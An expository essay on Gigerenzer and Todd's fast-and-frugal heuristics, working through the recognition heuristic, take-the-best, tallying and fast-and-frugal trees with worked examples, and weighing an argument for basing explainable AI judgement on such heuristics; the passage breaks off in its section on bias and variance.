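# Fast-and-frugal heuristics as a model for explainable judgement in AI systems

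## The research programme and the argument for giving its heuristics to machines

A heuristic is a simple rule for judging or deciding from only part of the available information. Since the 1990s, Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and their colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin have argued that people make many judgements by such rules, and that these judgements are often good. They call the rules fast because they take little computation and frugal because they use little information. A fast-and-frugal heuristic has to be precise enough to program, so it must specify how to search for information, when to stop searching, and how to decide.

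Gigerenzer and Todd's *Fast and Frugal Heuristics*, the opening chapter of the group's 1999 book *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart*, begins with a man who arrives at a hospital with a heart attack. Doctors at a San Diego medical centre measured up to 19 things about such a patient on admission. The statistician Leo Breiman and his colleagues designed a decision tree that needs at most three of them. A patient whose systolic blood pressure is below 91 is classed as high risk without further questions. Otherwise, a patient under 62.5 years old is classed as low risk. An older patient is classed as high risk if he has sinus tachycardia (a racing heartbeat) and low risk if he does not. The tree never weighs one answer against another, so a patient's age cannot make up for low blood pressure. Even so, it classified patients more accurately than some much more complex statistical methods did.

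Blood pressure, age and heartbeat are cues, which are pieces of information used to infer something that can't be observed directly. The thing being inferred is the criterion, in this case whether the patient's life is in danger, and a judgement is right if it matches the criterion. By the 1950s, Egon Brunswik, a psychologist of perception, had described the mind in much the same way, as using uncertain signs to make inferences about a world it can't access directly.

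### Simon's bounded rationality

The Berlin group builds on the work of Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, psychology and early artificial intelligence. Simon criticised the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows all his options, foresees their consequences and can calculate which is best. In 1955 he proposed replacing him with an agent that has the information and computing power of real organisms in their actual surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry traces the name "bounded rationality" to a 1957 book of his. One of his arguments was that a chess player using the exact method of game theory would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe. If people cannot play chess by exact calculation, there is little reason to think they handle the rest of life that way.

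Simon suggested that people often satisfice instead. They set an aspiration level, which is a threshold for what would be good enough, then look at the options one at a time and take the first that meets it. For example, a driver who decides in advance to accept any parking space within two streets of the theatre parks in the first one she sees. She doesn't need to estimate the chance of finding a better space, and she never finds out whether there was one round the corner.

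Simon at first regarded this as second best, writing that people satisfice "because they have not the wits to maximize". The Berlin group disagrees because of the other half of Simon's idea, which concerned the environment. Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, recalls that Simon compared mind and environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors. Studying one blade alone does not explain how the scissors cut. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, complain that psychology mostly neglected the environment, and that Simon sometimes did too.

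They call this ecological rationality. A heuristic is ecologically rational to the degree that it fits the structure of the environment where someone uses it, so no heuristic is rational or irrational in itself. Similarly, a bird that picks insects off leaves does well where insects sit on plants and badly where they fly. Gigerenzer says he introduced the term because others had taken over Simon's term, "bounded rationality". Economists used it to mean optimisation under constraints, and psychologists who studied cognitive bias used it to mean irrationality.

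### The programme of the ABC Research Group

ABC stands for the Center for Adaptive Behavior and Cognition, the group's home at the institute. The group studies each heuristic in four steps. First, it writes the heuristic down as a computational model. Second, it works out, mostly by mathematics, what sort of environment would suit the heuristic. Third, it compares the heuristic with standard statistical methods on real data, for which it assembled 20 data sets on subjects as varied as German city populations, fish fertility and high-school dropout rates. Fourth, it runs experiments to find out whether and when people use the heuristic. The results of the later steps then inform the first.

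The third step depends on how judgements are scored. Much earlier work on human rationality used what the group calls coherence criteria, which test whether a person's judgements obey the laws of logic and probability and agree with one another. Todd and Gigerenzer prefer correspondence criteria, which compare a judgement with the world and consider its accuracy, its speed and how much information it required. They are willing to accept some incoherence in return for doing well on these measures. One of their heuristics can rank city A above B, B above C and C above A, and still get a fair share of such comparisons right.

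Judging a rule by correspondence requires a fact to check its answers against, which limits the kind of question the programme studies. John Payne and his colleagues had earlier examined how people use simple rules to choose among gambles or job candidates. These choices are preferences, with no outside fact to check them against, so Payne's group scored each rule by how closely it matched a weighted sum of all the considerations. A simple rule could therefore at best equal the weighted sum. The Berlin group studies questions with factual answers, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants or which team will win. On these questions a simple rule can be more accurate than the weighted sum, and the group reports that it sometimes is.

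The adaptive toolbox is the collection of heuristics that a mind draws on. The mind uses different heuristics for different problems, as a mechanic uses different spanners for different parts of an engine, whereas Leibniz dreamed of one universal language of reasoning that would settle every question. The toolbox also holds the rules for searching, stopping and deciding that make up heuristics, and recombining these parts can produce new ones. In 2000, Todd and Gigerenzer acknowledged that they had not yet addressed how a mind selects one heuristic over another for a given problem. They also doubted that simple heuristics would ever account for creative work such as devising a scientific theory.

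### Optimisation under constraints

Economists accounted for people's limits by assuming that people still choose the best option but also weigh the time, money and effort needed to find it. On this view, a person gathers information until another piece would not be worth the resources needed to get it. Gigerenzer and Todd test the proposal on the example of Charles Darwin, who at 29 listed reasons on a scrap of paper in two columns headed "Marry" and "Not Marry".

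A Darwin of unlimited rationality would list every consequence of marrying, give each a probability *p* and a utility *u* (a number for how much he would value it), and work out

*EU*(marry) = *p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*u*ₙ.

He would do the same for staying single and pick the larger total. The whole calculation would take him years. Suppose instead that Darwin optimises under constraints and has so far listed two consequences of marrying, children and a constant companion. Before he looks for a third, he must decide whether the search is worthwhile. To do so, he must consider what the third might be, how probable and valuable it is, and how far it could shift his decision, which is the knowledge the first Darwin needed. He must also weigh the search against other uses of his time, such as studying barnacles. That comparison takes time too, so he must first decide whether to make it,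 and so on without end. Gigerenzer and Todd conclude that even the first Darwin would finish sooner.

The regress is a problem for anyone who thinks that people carry out this calculation. But many economists, following Milton Friedman, claim only that people behave *as if* they maximised utility, and that a theory should be judged by its predictions. The regress doesn't count against that position, so the remaining dispute is about how well the models predict and whether the steps of a decision are worth describing at all. On prediction, Gigerenzer cites a group of economists who reviewed 50 years of evidence in 2014 and found that utility functions had little or no power to predict choices in data that hadn't been used to fit them.

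### The dispute over heuristics and biases

The better-known work on heuristics, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, gave the word a bad reputation. From the early 1970s, they showed in many experiments that people's answers depart from the laws of probability. They attributed the errors to a few mental shortcuts, such as availability, which means judging by what comes easily to mind.

Their taxi-cab problem shows the method. A cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night, in a city where 85 per cent of cabs are Green and 15 per cent are Blue. A witness says that the cab was Blue, and tests show that he identifies colours correctly 80 per cent of the time. Subjects were asked how probable it was that the cab was Blue. Out of 100 such accidents, Blue cabs would cause 15, and the witness would correctly call 12 of those cabs Blue. Green cabs would cause the other 85, and he would wrongly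 call 17 of those cabs Blue. So when he says "Blue", he is right 12 times in 29, or about 41 per cent of the time. The most common answer among several hundred subjects was 80 per cent. Those who gave it had relied on the witness and ignored the proportions of Green and Blue cabs, which statisticians call the base rate.

Gigerenzer objects to both the experiments and the standard used to judge people's answers. In a related problem, people read a personality sketch, supposedly drawn at random from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and judge whether it describes an engineer. They tend to neglect these proportions, but the experimenters had in fact made up the sketch. When Gigerenzer's group let people draw descriptions from a real urn, he reports, the neglect largely went away. He also argues that a departure from probability theory is not automatically a mistake, since the theory's assumptions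 may not fit the situation. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended people's usual answer to the taxi-cab problem, arguing that the problem is worded so loosely that using the base rate would be the error.

Neutral accounts of Kahneman and Tversky's 1996 reply are hard to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they called the disagreement merely terminological. Gigerenzer, who says he writes as a contestant, remembers them defending their norms and accusing him of "normative agnosticism". *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart*, an outside commentary in Behavioral Scientist, describes the debate as often "more of framing than substance". This is partly right, since both camps believe that people rely on simple rules, and Tversky and Kahneman said more than once that the rules sometimes succeed. But a judgement can be checked against probability theory or against the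 facts, and the two standards can give different verdicts. The taxi-cab problem, as posed, allows only the first, because the case is invented and there are no facts to check.

### From people to machines

Computer scientists use "heuristic" in another sense, for a shortcut that guides a program's search when there are too many possible moves or solutions to examine. Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell studied such heuristics in chess and in puzzles where letters stand for digits, where all the possibilities are fixed. The Berlin group kept Newell and Simon's requirement that models be precise enough to program, but instead of puzzles it studied heuristics for estimating unknown facts, such as the size of a city or the danger a patient is in.

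The heuristics can run as programs, so machines can use them too, and the group said so from the start. In the abstract of their 2000 précis, Todd and Gigerenzer offer the heuristics to "both living organisms and artificial systems". From an engineering standpoint, they write, the heuristics suggest how to build artificial decision-makers that do not need vast knowledge or computing power. The heart attack tree might describe how an unaided doctor thinks, or it might go into an emergency-room machine. In *Simple Inference Heuristics versus Complex Decision Machines*, a 1999 essay, Todd points to robotics as a precedent. Some engineers had given up on robots that built a complete model of the room before moving, and tried layers of simple rules instead (go forward while the path is clear; if something blocks it, back up and turn a little). The robots became faster and more robust.

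Both texts say that someone designing heuristics for artificial agents can skip the fourth research step, which asks whether people use them. Gigerenzer's later proposal, which he calls psychological AI, does start from the heuristics people use. His conference talk *Psychological AI* (2021) recommends studying experts' heuristics and programming them into software. He presents this as Simon's original vision of AI, which in his view failed because Simon and others tried it on stable problems such as chess. *Director Emeritus Gerd Gigerenzer*, a research report from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, gives the example of a short decision tree for identifying volatile banks.

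### The argument in six premises

It is tempting to go further and let human heuristics guide a machine's judgements about right and wrong, with the added attraction that a simple rule is easy to explain. The argument for doing so is a reconstruction from claims that several authors make separately:

1. Simple heuristics are accurate in environments that suit them.
2. People rely on such heuristics.
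3. Machines can run them with comparable results.
4. To explain a system that runs a simple rule, it is enough to state the rule.
5. What holds for judgements of fact also holds for normative judgements, that is, judgements about what ought to be done or is permissible.
6. The conditions that make heuristics good for people also hold for machines.

Therefore human heuristics are a sound basis for explainable normative judgement by AI.

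The first three premises come nearly unchanged from the Berlin group. The second is needed because the conclusion is about *human* heuristics; an engineer who only wanted a good simple rule could do without it. The fourth expands a line from the slides of the 2021 talk, where Gigerenzer writes that "simplicity enables transparency".

The fifth has no single source. The 2000 précis conjectures that social norms and proverbs work as heuristics because they spare people from weighing costs and benefits. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), a study of how people judge queue-jumping and similar rule-breaking, treats established moral rules as heuristics and argues that AI systems need to know how humans make moral judgements in order to work well with them. It also says that it studies what people think is right, as distinct from what is right. Gigerenzer (2008), in *Moral intuition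 = fast and frugal heuristics?*, similarly says that heuristics explain what people do and "are not normative ideals". He therefore supplies several of the premises without endorsing the conclusion.

The sixth mostly goes unstated. Todd comes close to stating it when he remarks that time limits constrain any realistic decision-making agent as well as the human mind. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) offers a version for moral decisions. It proposes a machine with a slow part that deliberates and produces justified decisions, and a fast part that learns to approximate them. The fast part acts when there is no time to deliberate, much as a person in a hurry might use a rule of thumb.

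## How the main heuristics work, step by step

The Berlin group tests many of its heuristics by asking which of two German cities has more inhabitants. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) use this city-size task as geneticists use the fruit fly, as a small, well-understood case for studying something general. Their list contains the 83 cities that had more than 100,000 inhabitants after German reunification, which makes 3,403 possible pairs. People have to answer from memory, and their answers can be checked against an almanac.

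The recognition heuristic, take-the-best and tallying are rules for choosing between two options. Fast-and-frugal trees instead sort a single case, such as a patient, into one of two classes.

### The recognition heuristic

In *Models of Ecological Rationality* (2002), Goldstein and Gigerenzer describe asking roughly a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio is larger. About two thirds of the Americans correctly chose San Diego. All of the Germans did, although about half of them had never heard of San Antonio. A sample this small proves very little, but a simple rule would produce this result.

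The person first searches by checking whether they have come across each city's name before. If exactly one name is familiar, they stop searching and decide that the familiar city is larger. Someone who has heard of Munich but not of Herne correctly infers that Munich is larger, since it has about a million more inhabitants. The rule gives the wrong answer for someone who has heard of Heidelberg, which is famous for its castle and university, but not of Wuppertal, which has nearly three times as many inhabitants on Gigerenzer and Goldstein's list. If both names are familiar, or neither is, the heuristic gives no answer and the person has to guess or use another rule.

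Recognition is all or nothing here. Someone who has lived in Munich and someone who has only seen the name on a beer mat both count as recognizing it, and nothing else they know about the city can reverse the choice. Norway rats seem to behave similarly. They prefer food they have smelled on another rat's breath to unfamiliar food, and in one experiment they did so even when the other rat was sick.

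The heuristic does better than chance only where recognition correlates with the criterion. Goldstein and Gigerenzer explain how this can happen even when nobody can observe the criterion directly. Universities often keep the size of their endowments confidential, but newspapers tend to write more about rich universities than about poor ones, and people are more likely to recognise names they see often in the news. Recognising a university's name is therefore a clue that its endowment is large, even for someone who has never seen a figure.

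The recognition validity, written α, measures how strong the connection is. Take all the pairs in which a person recognises one city and not the other. Let *R* be the number of these pairs in which the recognised city is larger (the heuristic is right) and *W* the number in which it is smaller (the heuristic is wrong). Then

α = *R* / (*R* + *W*).

For University of Chicago students and German cities, α was about 0.8.

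### How recognising fewer cities can give a better score

Goldstein and Gigerenzer imagine three sisters in Paris who have to take a test on the 100 largest German cities. The youngest has never heard of any of them. The middle sister has heard of 50, mostly the bigger ones, so her recognition validity is 0.8. The eldest recognises all 100. When the middle or eldest sister recognises both cities in a pair, her other knowledge gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time, so her knowledge validity, β, is 0.6. All three use the recognition heuristic whenever they can.

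Suppose that someone recognises *n* of *N* cities. There are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible pairs. In *n*(*N* − *n*) of them she recognises exactly one city, in (*N* − *n*)(*N* − *n* − 1)/2 she recognises neither, and in *n*(*n* − 1)/2 she recognises both. She is right with probability α on the first kind of pair, ½ on the second (because she guesses) and β on the third. Dividing by the total number of pairs gives the share of questions that she can expect to get right:

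*f*(*n*) = [2*n*(*N* − *n*) / *N*(*N* − 1)] × α + [(*N* − *n*)(*N* − *n* − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1)] × ½ + [*n*(*n* − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1)] × β.

With 100 cities there are 4,950 pairs. At α = 0.8 and β = 0.6 the formula gives these scores:

| Cities recognised | Pairs with one recognised | Pairs with neither | Pairs with both | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (youngest sister) | 0 | 4,950 | 0 | 50.0% |
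| 50 (middle sister) | 2,500 | 1,225 | 1,225 | 67.6% |
| 60 | 2,400 | 780 | 1,770 | 68.1% |
| 99 | 99 | 0 | 4,851 | 60.4% |
| 100 (eldest sister) | 0 | 0 | 4,950 | 60.0% |

For the girl who recognises 60 cities, the sum is 2,400 × 0.8 + 780 × 0.5 + 1,770 × 0.6 = 3,372 right answers out of 4,950. This is the highest possible score with these two validities. The eldest sister knows the most but scores about eight percentage points lower, because she recognises every city and so can never use the recognition heuristic. Goldstein and Gigerenzer call this a less-is-more effect.

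The last two rows of the table show why the effect needs a recognition validity above the knowledge validity. Suppose the eldest sister forgets one city completely. She now recognises only one name in each of the 99 pairs that contain this city, and she answers them with accuracy α instead of β. The other pairs don't change, so her score rises if α is greater than β. If α is no greater than β, and her knowledge is at least as good as guessing, the effect can't occur. Her score is always an average of α, ½ and β, so in this case it can't exceed β, which is her score when she recognises every city.

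The middle sister's ignorance helps her because the cities she doesn't recognise are mostly small. If the 50 cities she recognises were a random selection, her recognition validity would be about 0.5 and she would score only 52.5 per cent.

The formula holds α and β fixed as *n* changes. This is reasonable for comparing different people, since the Chicago students had a recognition validity of about 0.8 whether they recognised many German cities or few. But when one person learns a new name, both validities can shift. Goldstein and Gigerenzer therefore simulated a person learning the names of the 83 cities one by one. They ordered the cities by how many of 67 Chicago students recognised each one, beginning with Munich and Berlin. After each new name, they tested the simulated person on all the pairs.

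When the program had only the cities' names, its score rose and then fell back to chance as it recognised more cities, much as the formula predicts. In other runs, it also had facts about each city it recognised. With one useful fact per city (whether it had ever been an exposition site), the score still fell once the program recognised more than 58 cities. With two facts, recognising all 83 cities was worse than recognising only 23. With nine facts, which is probably more than any German knows about all these cities, the effect almost disappeared. The condition on α and β predicts this, since more facts raise the knowledge validity and so reduce the benefit of not recognising some cities.

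### Take-the-best

Someone who recognises both cities has to use what else she knows. Gigerenzer and Goldstein gave their simulated people nine cues, each a yes/no question about a city. A cue tells a pair of cities apart if the answer is "yes" for one city and "no" for the other. Its validity is defined in the same way as recognition validity: among the pairs that the cue tells apart, let *R* be the number in which the city with the "yes" is larger and *W* the number in which it is smaller. The cue validity is then

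*v* = *R* / (*R* + *W*).

For example, when only one of two cities has a football team in the top German league, that city is larger in 87 per cent of cases, so this cue has a validity of 0.87. A cue with a validity of 0.5 would be useless. The table below also gives each cue's discrimination rate, which is the share of all pairs in which the two cities differ on that cue.

| Cue | Validity | Discrimination rate |
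|---|---|---|
| Is the city the national capital? | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Was it ever an exposition site? | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| Does it have a team in the top football league? | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Is it on the Intercity rail line? | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Is it a state capital? | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Is its licence-plate code a single letter? | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| Does it have a university? | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Is it in the industrial belt? | 0.56 | 0.30 |
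| Was it in East Germany? | 0.51 | 0.27 |

A very reliable cue may still decide few pairs. The national capital is always the larger city in a pair, but only one city is the capital, so this cue decides 82 of the 3,403 pairs. The university cue is much less reliable but decides half of all pairs.

Take-the-best goes through the cues from the most valid to the least valid:

1. If only one of the two cities is familiar, choose it. If neither is, guess. If both are, go on.
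2. Take the most valid cue not yet tried, and recall its value for each city.
3. If the answer is "yes" for one city and "no" or unknown for the other, stop and choose the city with the "yes". Otherwise return to step 2.
4. If no cues are left, guess.

Step 1 is the recognition heuristic, used here as part of a larger rule. Step 2 is the search rule, and step 3 combines the stopping rule with the decision rule.

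Suppose someone who has heard of both Hamburg and Cologne, and knows all the facts about them, has to judge which has more inhabitants. The first four cues don't distinguish the cities, because neither is the national capital and both have been exposition sites, have a team in the top league, and are on the Intercity line. The fifth cue is whether a city is a state capital. Only Hamburg is, so the person stops searching and chooses Hamburg. This is correct, since Hamburg has about 1.65 million inhabitants and Cologne about 950,000 in Gigerenzer and Goldstein's figures. The sixth cue, a single-letter licence plate, would favour Cologne (K) over Hamburg (HH), but the person never considers it.

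A rule of this kind is called noncompensatory because no number of weaker cues can outweigh the one that decides. It is also called lexicographic, after the way a dictionary orders words. People compare 512 and 498 in the same way. They see that the first digit is higher in 512 and stop, even though both remaining digits are higher in 498.

Take-the-best needs much less information than a rule that uses all the available information. In the simulations, it looked up an average of 5.9 values per pair of cities, out of a maximum of 20 (nine cues plus recognition for each city). It also doesn't need the cues' validities, only the order of those validities and the direction in which each cue points. But someone has to supply the order, and in these simulations Gigerenzer and Goldstein supplied the correct one.

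To find out how much the order of the cues matters, they changed the search rule and kept the rest of the heuristic the same. One variant, called Minimalist, tries the cues in random order. On average, its accuracy was only about one percentage point lower than that of take-the-best, but the gap was about four points when the simulated person recognised every city and knew every fact. Another variant, Take the Last, starts with whichever cue settled the previous question, whether or not the answer was right.

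Take the Last at first beat every other method by about ten percentage points because the researchers had unintentionally presented the pairs in an order that suited it. They paired the largest city with every other city, then did the same with the second largest, and so on. A cue that had just favoured the largest city was likely to favour it again in the next question. When they shuffled the pairs, Take the Last did slightly worse than Minimalist.

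### Tallying

Tallying uses every cue but treats them all as equally important. It can search the cues in any order and stops only when none are left. Its decision rule is to count the positive values for each option and choose the option with more, or guess if there is a tie. Negative and unknown values add nothing to the count.

Hamburg and Cologne tie under tallying, with five positive values each, because Hamburg's status as a state capital and Cologne's licence plate cancel out. Someone who tallies would have to guess, whereas take-the-best gives the right answer.

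Gigerenzer and Goldstein also describe a pair on which the two rules give opposite answers. Someone has heard of two cities, *a* and *b*, and knows the following about them:

| Cue | Validity | City *a* | City *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue 1 | 0.90 | yes | no |
| Cue 2 | 0.80 | unknown | yes |
| Cue 3 | 0.70 | no | yes |
| Cue 4 | 0.60 | unknown | no |
| Cue 5 | 0.51 | unknown | unknown |

Take-the-best stops at cue 1 and chooses *a*. Tallying finds one positive value for *a* and two for *b*, and chooses *b*. (Gigerenzer and Goldstein also count recognition as a cue, which adds one point to each side and changes nothing.)

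Which rule gives the better answer depends on whether the cues make their mistakes independently of one another. If unknown values count as "no" and the two cities are equally likely to be the larger one before any cue is considered, cue 1 alone makes the odds 9 to 1 in favour of *a*. Cue 2 alone makes them 4 to 1 in favour of *b*, and cue 3 alone makes them 7 to 3 in favour of *b*. If the mistakes are independent, cues 2 and 3 together give odds of 28 to 3 for *b*, or about 9.3 to 1. This slightly outweighs cue 1, so *b* is the better choice by about 51 per cent to 49. But cues often overlap. If cue 3 is usually positive in the same cities as cue 2, it adds little information, and *a* becomes the better choice. Neither rule checks for this overlap. Take-the-best works as if the weaker cues would not have changed the answer, while tallying gives every cue equal weight.

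Rules that weight the cues also disagree. If the person weights each positive value by the cue's validity and adds up the weights, *b* still wins. If she also subtracts the weights of the negative values, *a* wins. If she instead adds one point for every "yes" and subtracts one for every "no", the two cities tie. These rules use the same facts and differ only in how they weight the cues and handle missing knowledge.

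Tallying can also classify a single case. Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer (2022), in *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics*, give the example of the Keys to the White House, a method the historian Allan Lichtman uses to forecast American presidential elections. He judges 13 statements true or false, mostly about the achievements of the party in power, such as economic growth or a lack of scandals. If at least eight favour that party, Lichtman forecasts that it will win. A small economic boom therefore counts as much as a major military success. Wang and colleagues credit the method with predicting the winner in nine of ten elections, beginning in 1984. It failed in 2024, when Lichtman predicted that Kamala Harris would win. Eleven elections are too few to show how reliable the method is.

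### Fast-and-frugal trees

A fast-and-frugal tree is a series of yes/no questions in a fixed order. At each question before the last, one answer is an exit, which ends the search and assigns the case to a class, and the other answer leads to the next question. Both answers to the last question are exits, so a tree with *m* questions has *m* + 1 exits.

The heart attack tree has three questions and four exits. A man of 45 might have a systolic blood pressure of 85 and a normal heartbeat. His pressure is below 91, so the tree classes him as high risk at the first question. A woman of 75 might have a blood pressure of 110 and a normal heartbeat. Her pressure is not below 91 and she is over 62.5, so the doctor goes on to the third question, whether her heart is racing. It is not, so the tree classes her as low risk. If she had been 60 with a racing heartbeat, the tree would have classed her as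 low risk at the second question, regardless of her heartbeat.

The tree is quick to compute, but the information it needs may take time to collect. The blood pressure question is about the lowest reading in the first 24 hours. A doctor can class a patient as high risk as soon as one reading falls below 91, but strictly speaking she has to wait the full 24 hours before classing anyone as low risk.

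Building the tree was also much harder than using it. Breiman's group used a statistical method called classification and regression trees, in which a computer tries many questions and cut-offs on the records of past patients and keeps those that best separate the patients who were in danger from the rest. This is probably why the age limit is 62.5 and not a round number. Todd and Gigerenzer acknowledge that building such trees can take a lot of computation, and say that their own heuristics can avoid this. Wang and colleagues recommend ordering the questions by how well each predicts the outcome by itself, for example by how often a "yes" means danger. Cut-offs are less well understood, and people often set them by convention or experience.

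A tree can miss a case by classing a patient in danger as low risk, or raise a false alarm by classing a safe patient as high risk. The designer can trade one kind of mistake for the other by changing which answer exits the tree at each question. The heart attack tree checks for three danger signs, first low blood pressure, then age over 62.5, then a racing heartbeat. If this order is fixed, the first two questions can each exit either to high risk when the sign is present or to low risk when it is absent, which makes four possible trees. The last column of the table shows how many of the eight possible combinations of signs each tree classes as high risk.

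| Blood pressure question exits to | Age question exits to | Who is high risk | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| high risk | high risk | anyone with at least one sign | 7 of 8 |
| high risk | low risk | anyone with low blood pressure, or with both other signs | 5 of 8 |
| low risk | high risk | anyone with low blood pressure and at least one other sign | 3 of 8 |
| low risk | low risk | only those with all three signs | 1 of 8 |

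Breiman's tree is in the second row. Every patient who is high risk in one row is also high risk in all the rows above it, so moving down the table can only remove patients from the high-risk class. Some of those removed will have been false alarms, and others will be people in real danger whom the tree now misses. Wang and colleagues report a general proof that, other things being equal, a tree with early alarm exits misses fewer cases and raises more false alarms than one with later alarm exits. They compare choosing the exits to setting the threshold on a detector.

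The order of the questions also affects who is classed as high risk. If the designer keeps the exits of Breiman's tree but asks about age before blood pressure, anyone over 62.5 is immediately high risk, and a younger patient is high risk only if he has both low blood pressure and a racing heartbeat. The woman of 75 moves from low risk to high risk, and the man of 45 moves from high risk to low. The number of alarms now depends mainly on how many patients are over 62.5, since age alone is enough to raise the alarm for all of them.

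A doctor can ask three questions in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, and each order allows the four exit patterns in the table, so the same three cues make 24 different trees. Many of these trees classify patients identically. For instance, if a single sign is enough for an alarm, the order affects only how soon the doctor can stop asking. The 24 trees therefore give only eight different ways of classifying patients.

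Which of these is best depends partly on how bad each mistake is. A seriously ill patient sent to an ordinary bed may die, while a mildly ill patient sent to the coronary care unit takes up an expensive bed unnecessarily. In simulations that Wang and colleagues describe, trees that raise the alarm early brought higher net benefits when missed cases were counted as worse than false alarms, and trees that raise it late did better when false alarms were counted as worse. The designer can use patient records to count how many mistakes of each kind a tree makes, but still has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed case, a number that doesn't appear in the finished tree.

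## When ignoring information makes predictions better

Gigerenzer and his colleagues in Berlin hold that a rule that ignores most of the information can predict better than a method that uses all of it, even when the extra information takes no time or effort to gather. This goes beyond trading accuracy for speed, as a doctor in a hurry might. If they are right, simple rules could be the better choice even for a machine with computing power to spare.

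### The comparison on 20 data sets

The best-known evidence comes from a chapter that Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein wrote for the group's 1999 book. They compared four methods on the group's 20 data sets. The task was to predict which of two objects has the higher value on a criterion, for example which of two houses sold for more or which of two mammal species sleeps longer. Minimalist and take-the-best decide by a single cue, as in the city-size task. Dawes's rule, named after the psychologist Robyn Dawes, is a form of tallying that subtracts the number of cues against an option from the number in its favour. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, weights the cues so that their weighted sum fits the known cases as closely as possible.

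All four methods need some information from known cases before anyone can use them. Regression needs the weights, take-the-best needs the order of the cues, and even Minimalist and Dawes's rule need the direction in which each cue points. The researchers therefore scored each method twice, once on the cases that had supplied this information (fitting) and once on cases they had held back. Todd and Gigerenzer report the averages:

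| Method | Correct on new cases | Correct when fitting | Cues looked up, out of 7.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 71% | 75% | 2.4 |
| Dawes's rule | 69% | 73% | 7.7 |
| Multiple regression | 68% | 77% | 7.7 |
| Minimalist | 65% | 69% | 2.2 |

Regression fits the known cases best, but its score falls by nine percentage points on new cases, while the scores of the other three methods fall by only four. On new cases, take-the-best scores three points higher than regression, and it looks up less than a third of the cues.

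Todd and Gigerenzer also report that the heuristics did nearly as well as much more sophisticated Bayesian methods, a result that is quoted less often. They mean this as praise for the heuristics, but it implies that the most accurate methods in the group's tests used a great deal of information and calculation.

The set-up also helped the simple rules by discarding detail that regression could have used. The researchers turned every numerical cue into a yes/no cue by splitting it at the median, so a house's living space became "large" or "small". In *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, Şimşek later tested weighted sums on 51 data sets, including these 20. The weighted sums were right 79 per cent of the time on average with the original numbers and 74 per cent with the split ones.

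The column of cues looked up counts only the cues a method uses to make a decision. Putting the cues in order for take-the-best first requires all the cue values for the known cases.

On some tasks, using less information makes predictions less accurate. Another of the group's studies tested how well an organism's intention, such as fighting or courting, could be judged from its movements. A neural network (a program that learns by adjusting many numerical connections) combined a set of motion cues and identified the intention in over 80 per cent of trials. A heuristic that ruled out one possibility after another used half of these cues and was right about two thirds of the time, which was similar to trained human observers but well below the network.

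### Bias, variance and noise

Regression loses so much accuracy on new cases because it overfits, meaning that its weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample. If the only three houses with a fireplace in a small sample happen to be expensive for other reasons, regression will give fireplaces a large weight, which will make its predictions for other houses less accurate.

Statisticians analyse this by splitting the expected error of a prediction into parts. Suppose that the quantity to be predicted is *y* = *f*(*x*) + ε, where *f*(*x*) is the part that depends on the cues *x*, and ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². A method learns from a random sample of cases and produces a prediction *p*. A different sample would have produced a somewhat different *p*. Write *m* for the average of these predictions over all possible samples. The error on a new case is then

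*y* − *p* = ε + (*f*(*x*) − *m*) + (*m* − *p*).

Squaring this and averaging over samples and noise makes the cross terms vanish, since ε and *m* − *p* both average zero and are independent of each other. What remains is

expected squared error = (*f*(*x*) − *m*)² + average of (*m* − *p*)² + σ².

The term (*f*(*x*) − *m*)² is the squared bias, which is large if the method is wrong on average. The average of (*m* − *p*)² is the variance, which is large if the method's predictions change a lot from one sample to another. No method can remove the noise, σ².

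A new café owner wants to predict how many customers will come each day. The true average is 110, and the daily numbers have a standard deviation of 30, so the noise variance is 900. She could predict the average of the days she has seen. This has no bias, but after *n* days its variance is 900/*n*. Or she could ignore her own records and always predict 100, because that is what other cafés in the town get. This has a squared bias of 10² = 100 and no variance, so its expected squared error is always 100 + 900 = 1,000. After four days, her own average has an expected squared error of 225 + 900 = 1,125, so she does better by ignoring her records. After nine days the two methods are equal. After 36 days her own average has the lower error, 925.

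Regression resembles the café owner's average, and the heuristics resemble the fixed guess of 100, although most of them learn a little from the data. Regression has to estimate all its weights together from the same few cases while allowing for overlap between the cues. Take-the-best considers each cue's validity separately and uses the validities only to order the cues, so an error in one does no harm unless it puts two cues in the wrong order. The order can still be overfitted if a computer tries all 362,880 possible orders of nine cues and picks the one that best fits the known cases. Todd and Gigerenzer report that the simpler ordering by validity can predict new cases better.

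The formula is exact only for squared errors. In a choice between two options, an error in the estimate matters only if it leads to the wrong choice, so bias and variance no longer add up in the same way. But sample size has a similar effect. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, reanalysed the house-price data, which cover 22 houses (231 pairs) and ten cues. Take-the-best predicted the remaining pairs better than regression when both learned from 20 pairs, but regression did better when they learned from 100.

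### When one cue gives the same answer as all of them

A rule with low variance also needs low bias to be accurate. The café owner's fixed guess works because 100 is close to 110. A fixed guess of 200 would be far off however many days she had seen. So there must be a reason the heuristics' bias is often small.

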